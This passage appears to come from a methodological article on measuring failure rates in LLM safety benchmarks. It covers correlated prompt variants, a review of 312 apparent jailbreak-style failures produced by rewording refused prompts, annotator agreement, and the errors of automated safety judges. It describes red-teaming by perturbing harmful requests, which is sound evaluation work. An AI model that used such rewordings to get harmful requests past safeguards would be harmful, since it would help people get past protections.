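$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent prompts would have the variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the earlier formula, with $r$ for the correlation:

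$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With $n = 900$, $m = 9$ and $r = 0.5$, the result is $900/5 = 180$, so the 900 self-harm rows carry as much information about the average failure rate as 180 independent prompts. This is more than the original 100 prompts but far fewer than the 900 fraud prompts. At a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. Treating all the rows as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

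Adding more variants soon stops helping. If there are $S$ seeds, the effective sample size can never exceed $S/r$, however many variants each seed has. For 100 seeds, the formula gives:

| Variants per seed | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 188 | 150 | 120 |
| 5 | 227 | 167 | 125 |
| 9 | 265 | 180 | 129 |
| 20 | 299 | 190 | 131 |
| No limit | 333 | 200 | 133 |

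These values of $r$ are realistic. Zhou and colleagues do not report $r$, but their failure rates allow a rough estimate with a beta-binomial model, which gives each seed its own probability of failure. The estimates are about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.5 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. $r$ will differ with other operators, so a tester should estimate it from the results of each test.

Another example is MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 school problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that its standard error was 1.88 times as large when translations of the same problem were grouped as when all the questions were treated as independent. That corresponds to $r = 0.28$ and an effective sample size of about 700.

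### Averaging within seeds first

A simple way to avoid overstating the evidence is to calculate one result per seed before averaging over the category. If seed $s$ has $m_s$ variants with results $y_{sj}$, and the category has $S$ seeds, then

$$\bar{y}_s = \frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j=1}^{m_s} y_{sj}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bar{y}_s, \qquad SE(f) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S}(\bar{y}_s-f)^2}{S(S-1)}}$$

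*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one of its measurements, counting every response as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Averaging within seeds changes the standard error, but it changes the failure rate only when seeds have different numbers of variants. Suppose one seed has nine usable variants, all of which fail, and two other seeds have three each, none of which fail. Weighting all variants equally gives a failure rate of 9 out of 15, or 60%, while averaging within seeds gives 33%. Unequal numbers are common because testers usually have to discard some faulty variants.

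Miller recommends comparing two models by averaging the differences between their scores on each question. With variants, the tester can calculate the difference for each seed. This usually gives a more precise comparison because the same requests tend to be difficult for different models.

The standard error is unreliable when there are few seeds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. SORRY-Bench has only ten seeds per class, so a tester should report results for broader categories, even with 20 variants of each seed. In the simulations of grouped questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave accurate intervals at all sample sizes.

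Results without any failures contain no information about $r$. Treating 900 rows as independent would give a 95% upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. Assuming an $r$ of 0.5 reduces the effective sample size to 180 and raises the bound to 1.7%, but Kaur points out that this is only an approximation, since the formula requires a real count of independent trials. Counting seeds is safer. If none of 100 seeds failed in any of its nine wordings, the upper bound on the share of such requests that fail in at least one of the nine is 3.0%.

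### When to use variants and when to write new seeds

Variants are the right way to test whether a model is robust to changes in wording. A developer might want to know whether a safety instruction still works when users make spelling mistakes, or whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Tamil. The developer needs the same requests in every wording, because if the requests also differed, it would be unclear whether the wording caused a change in the model's response.

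New seeds are necessary when a category lacks certain kinds of harm. Variants of existing seeds can miss a model's failures, as they did with the model that Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned. Across three system-prompt settings, the judge counted only 9 of its 22,971 responses to SORRY-Bench variants as compliance, and a manual check found no substantial help in any of them. But all those variants came from 403 requests, and the same model refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Although the two tests used different judges, the gap is too large to dismiss.

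New seeds also give a more precise average for the same number of rows. For a fixed $n$, the variance is lowest when $m = 1$, so a new request is always the better choice when it is as easy to get as a variant. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. The best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings. Wording may matter more in safety tests, where persuasion has large effects.

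In practice, a good new request costs more than a variant. If writing and checking a seed costs $c_1$, and creating, running and judging each wording costs $c_2$, a standard result from survey design gives the number of wordings that makes the average most precise for a given budget:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2} \times \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If a seed costs 20 times as much as a wording, this gives four or five wordings per seed at $r = 0.5$, and two or three at $r = 0.75$. Running all 20 of SORRY-Bench's operators on every seed is worthwhile for studying the operators, but to measure a category's failure rate, the money would be better spent on more seeds with a few wordings each.

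## Checking that variants and verdicts are valid

When a model refuses a seed prompt but seems to comply with a variant, the failure may not be real. The variant may no longer be the same request, or the judge may have mislabelled the response.

Suppose an operator that deletes adjectives turns the seed "How do I sell a stolen bike?" into "How do I sell a bike?" The model answers, as it should, and the judge correctly records compliance, but the variant is faulty because the request is no longer harmful. Now suppose the variant keeps the word "stolen", and the model declines but explains how buyers can check a bike's history. A judge that relies on the topic may label this harmless response unsafe.

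Invalid variants or wrong verdicts create a false difference between categories if they are more common in some than in others. Deleting one adjective can make a request about stolen goods or forged tickets harmless, but rarely does so for a request about hurting someone. Judges also make more mistakes in some categories, such as those where models tend to follow a refusal with advice.

### A review of 312 apparent failures

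Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, measured both errors on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their method, LEST, starts from the safety claims in the two models' system cards. Three researchers reviewed 178 statements on mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness and bias. They accepted 56 as safety claims and then worked out which ones a benchmark could test:

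| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims in the two system cards | 56 |
| Testable by sending prompts to the model | 29 |
| Also exercised by at least one selected SORRY-Bench prompt | 17 |
| Also contradicted if the model complies with a harmful request | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

Most of the untestable claims concern internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat. A testable claim counted as exercised only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that a prompt tested that specific claim and didn't just share its topic. Of the 29 testable claims, 12 had no suitable prompt. A benchmark can therefore have many prompts about violence and still not test a developer's claims about violence.

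The team selected 97 seed prompts from 15 SORRY-Bench categories and reworded them with seven operators. These replace words with near-synonyms, insert a modifier, delete a modifier, switch from first to third person or back, paraphrase the whole request, or swap one identity group for another. A variant could go through several operators in a row. Automatic checks removed variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the seed in meaning or too close to it in wording, which left 1,836 variants.

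Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Three classifiers then labelled each response to a variant, with the majority deciding, and flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance. For each one, three researchers independently judged whether the variant kept the seed's harmful intent and whether the response really complied. They could answer yes, no or unclear, and discussed their disagreements. Their answers divide the 312 cases as follows:

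| Result of the review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The variant had lost the harmful intent | 159 | 51.0% |
| The response did not really comply | 94 | 30.1% |
| The reviewers could not settle one of the two questions | 40 | 12.8% |
| Confirmed failure | 19 | 6.1% |

Changed meaning therefore accounts for more rejections than wrong verdicts do, but the count of 94 wrong verdicts is a minimum because the researchers checked compliance only in the 135 cases where the variant had kept its intent or the intent was unclear. The classifiers were wrong in at least 70% of those cases.

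The 6.1% is the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, not the models' failure rate. The two models gave 3,417 responses to variants of seeds that they had refused. The classifiers flagged 9.1% of these responses, and the reviewers confirmed failures in 0.6% of all the responses. Of the 167 pairings of a model with a seed it had refused, 11 (6.6%) had at least one confirmed failure. The three percentages for confirmed failures have different denominators, so a report should give the denominator with each.

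Rerunning the prompts would not have exposed the false alarms, because a model will answer a harmless question, such as one about selling a bike, every time. The team sent every flagged variant to the model four more times, and about 80% of the new responses again counted as compliance.

A general check of the variants would not have been enough either. In a sample of 150 variants from the whole set, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. The gap arises because models answer harmless requests far more often than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants have become harmless, and a model answers 80% of those but 2% of the other 900. That gives 80 false failures and 18 real ones, even though 90% of the variants are still harmful.

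### The false difference between categories

The LEST results also show how misleading a comparison of categories can be. Adding up the published counts for both models and all seven operators gives:

| Harm area | Responses to variants of refused seeds | Flagged by classifiers | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
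| Violent and other harmful content | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |

According to the classifiers, the models failed five times as often on fairness as on violence, but most of that gap was an artefact. After the review, violence had the highest rate, though with only 19 confirmed failures this order is not reliable either. Counted by seed, fairness still has a slightly higher failure rate than violence, with failures on 3 of 33 refused seeds compared with 7 of 110.

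Fairness variants went through weaker automatic checks, which may explain part of the excess. The team did not apply the similarity check to identity swaps, because these change the wording on purpose. In the other two areas, it removed variants that the classifier WildGuard labeled harmless, but it did not do this for fairness, where WildGuard had misclassified some harmful prompts. Identity swaps produced 100 of the 312 flags but only three confirmed failures, while paraphrasing produced 95 flags and eight confirmed failures.

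Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the flagged cases, so their count excludes failures that the classifiers missed. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often, which makes it unclear how far human labels can serve as a standard.

### How well people agree

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two people choose the same label, can be high by chance. If 95% of responses are safe, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

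$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people.

Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on BeaverTails' safety label without correcting for chance. Since 55.36% of the labels are unsafe, chance agreement would be $0.5536^2 + 0.4464^2$, or 50.6%, which gives an estimated kappa of about 0.63. Kappa was 0.83 for the three trained annotators of SimpleSafetyTests and 0.56 for the LEST reviewers on their flagged cases. These differences reflect the material as well as the people. SimpleSafetyTests uses clear-cut prompts, while the LEST reviewers saw only cases that had already produced a surprising result.

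The 81.68% agreement rate in BeaverTails also shows why one annotator is not enough. If every crowdworker made mistakes independently at the same rate $e$, two of them would agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. At the observed agreement rate, each label would be wrong about 10% of the time, but the majority of three labels only about 3%. In practice the gain from a majority vote is smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous responses.

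### How automated judges compare with people

Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels to choose a judge for SORRY-Bench. For each of the 440 base prompts, six of the researchers labelled eight responses to the original wording and eight to reworded versions. They included reworded versions because responses to them are harder to judge. For example, some models only repeated a translated request, and persuasive prompts sometimes produced a list that looked like compliance but did not help with the request.

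The team used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them. The table shows the agreement with people, as Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Without extra training | After training on the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.390 | 0.808 |
| WildGuard | 0.606 | Not tested |
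| HarmBench classifier | 0.525 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.390 | Not tested |
| Keyword matching | 0.373 | Not tested |

After training, small models matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4o as judges and ran much faster. The trained Mistral model, which became the benchmark's official judge, took about 11 seconds to judge all 440 responses, compared with 260 for GPT-4o. But the training and test labels cover responses to the same 440 prompts, so the trained judges may do less well on new prompts. The ready-made classifiers were also at a disadvantage, since some of them are built to detect harmful content, while SORRY-Bench measures whether the response fulfils the request.

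Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered agreement in most cases. Agreement for Llama 3 8B fell below zero because the model often reacted to the unsafe request and refused to give a verdict. A tester should count missing verdicts in each category, since they may be concentrated among the most serious harms.

A single kappa says nothing about differences between harms. Vidgen and colleagues looked at these when they ran five automatic filters on their 3,000 labelled responses to SimpleSafetyTests in January 2024. The filters are now dated, but their errors are instructive. Four of them had these accuracies:

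| Filter | All responses | Safe responses | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a short instruction | 89% | 88% | 95% |
| Perspective API | 72% | 86% | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 70% | 81% | 29% |
| Mistral's moderation prompt | 45% | 38% | 75% |

About 80% of the responses were safe, so a filter that labelled everything safe would have had higher overall accuracy than every filter except GPT-4. OpenAI's filter caught 4% of the unsafe responses about scams and none of those about illegal items or physical harm. It had no class for scams or illegal items, but it had one for violence, so missing classes explain only some of these failures.

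LlamaGuard, the fifth filter, was about equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses overall, but on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders it correctly classified all the safe responses and only 1% of the unsafe ones. A model that failed on half of the prompts in this area would therefore appear to fail on 0.5%. GPT-4 was the most consistent filter, with an accuracy between 83% and 91% in every area.

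### Several judges and their disagreements

Combining several judges can cancel out some of the individual judges' errors. SafeBench uses a jury of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each given a different persona. Each model labels a response independently, receives the others' reasons, can revise its label, and then votes. Ying and colleagues compared the jury's verdicts with labels from five volunteers on 50 prompts from each of ten risk scenarios, out of 23, and found a kappa of 0.89.

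The jurors' average kappa with the final verdict rose from 0.37 before the discussion to 0.61 after it. This shows that the discussion increased consensus, but it doesn't show that the verdict became more accurate. The comparison with the volunteers is better evidence of accuracy, although it pools the ten scenarios, so a poor result in one of them could go unnoticed.

Judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels and found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with people.

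Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges on GPT-4o-mini's responses to two groups of requests based on AIR-Bench. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar overt harms. The table shows how well the judges agreed on whether the English responses were safe. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

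| Requests | Responses | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and automated decisions | 300 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence and other overt harms | 56 | 92% | 0.60 |

The 74% for advice is no better than chance. Most judges labelled nearly all the advice responses safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Switching to Haiku as the judge would sharply raise the failure rate for advice and change the rate for violence much less, even with the same model under test.

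The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. The violence group was also easier to judge, since GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests. Adding more judges would not settle whether personalised financial advice counts as unsafe, because the judges seem to apply different rules. The tester has to decide that first and then write the decision into the judge's instructions.

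### How false positives make a safe category look unsafe

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that accept audio, gives a realistic example of a judge's error rates. Its judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless related content, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention.

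Suppose a tester uses a similar judge on two categories of 200 prompts each. The model usually answers self-harm prompts with a refusal and supportive advice, which the judge often mislabels. It usually answers fraud prompts with a short refusal, which the judge nearly always labels correctly. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the judge catches every unsafe response.

| | Self-harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
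| Unsafe responses, all flagged | 2 | 10 |
| Safe responses | 198 | 190 |
| Safe responses flagged by mistake | 27 | 2 |
| Reported failure rate | 29/200 = 14.5% | 12/200 = 6.0% |
| True failure rate | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The model is five times as likely to fail on fraud prompts as on self-harm prompts, but its reported failure rate is more than twice as high for self-harm. Adding more prompts to each category would not correct this, because the judge would make the same mistakes on the additional responses.

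If $q$ is the reported failure rate, $a$ the judge's false-positive rate and $t$ the share of unsafe responses it catches, the true rate $f$ follows from

$$q = tf + a(1-f), \qquad f = \frac{q-a}{t-a}$$

For self-harm, $a$ is 27/198, or 13.6%, and the formula returns the true rate of 1.0%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This ignores missed failures, and it works for categories only if precision is measured separately for each one. In the example, 12 of the 41 flags are correct, so the pooled precision is 29%. Applying that to both categories gives 4.2% for self-harm and 1.8% for fraud, which is still the wrong order.

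Published error rates can't always go straight into the formula, because their denominators vary. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge on 270 responses. Both rates are shares of all 270 responses, which makes 10 false positives and 26 false negatives. The other published figures imply about 75 safe and 195 unsafe responses, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

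### A procedure for checking a test

A tester can check both the variants and the verdicts in six steps:

1. Before running the model, draw variants from every combination of category and operator. Annotators compare each variant with its seed and decide whether it still asks for the same harmful help. If an operator often changes the meaning, the tester drops it for that category or the whole dataset, as the WalledEval team did with rephrasing on XSTest.
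2. After running the model, collect every flagged response, or a random sample if there are too many, and a separate random sample of the responses judged safe. The flagged ones reveal false alarms, and the others reveal missed failures.
3. Label meaning and response separately. Annotators judge the meaning without seeing the response, and the response without seeing the judge's label or the model's name. They label the response even if the variant has changed meaning, because it still helps to measure the judge's errors.
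4. Have at least two people label each item, with a third to settle disagreements. Report raw agreement and kappa for each category, and the number of unsettled cases.
5. Correct the failure rate of each category with its own error rates, or withhold it if the evidence is too weak.
6. Run harmless counterparts of the prompts through the same operators and the same judge.

The samples in step 1 can be small for each combination of category and operator, but should be large enough for each category and each operator overall. With 14 categories and nine operators, sampling ten variants per combination means reading 1,260. That gives 90 variants per category and 140 per operator. Ten variants are too few to establish that a single combination is reliable, because an operator that makes 10% of its variants invalid has a 35% chance of producing no invalid ones in a sample of ten.

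The self-harm example shows when to withhold a result. Suppose the tester estimates the false-positive rate from 50 safe responses, of which the judge flagged seven. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 26%, so the corrected failure rate could be from zero to about 8%. It is better to read all 29 flagged responses, which takes an hour at most and removes the false alarms. The tester can then use the sample of unflagged responses to put an upper bound on the failures the judge missed. If neither check is practical, the report should give the category's number of prompts and mark its failure rate as unreliable.

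Testers also have to measure precision again for each new model, because it can drop sharply, as it did for ASTRAL's judge on o3-mini.

Harmless counterparts reveal errors that unsafe prompts cannot. When Vidgen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the SimpleSafetyTests prompts without any responses, it flagged all 100. They note that the set has no harmless prompts, so a filter that flags everything would get the same result. "How do I sell a used bike?" is a suitable counterpart to the question about the stolen one. If the judge flags an ordinary answer to it, that is a false positive. Misspelled and translated counterparts also show whether the model can understand such wording.

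Annotators should also check the harmless variants, because substituting a word can make a harmless request harmful. Models rarely refuse harmless requests, so these variants cannot be used to test how the judge handles a refusal followed by advice. To measure the judge's errors on such responses, people still need to read safe responses to the unsafe prompts.
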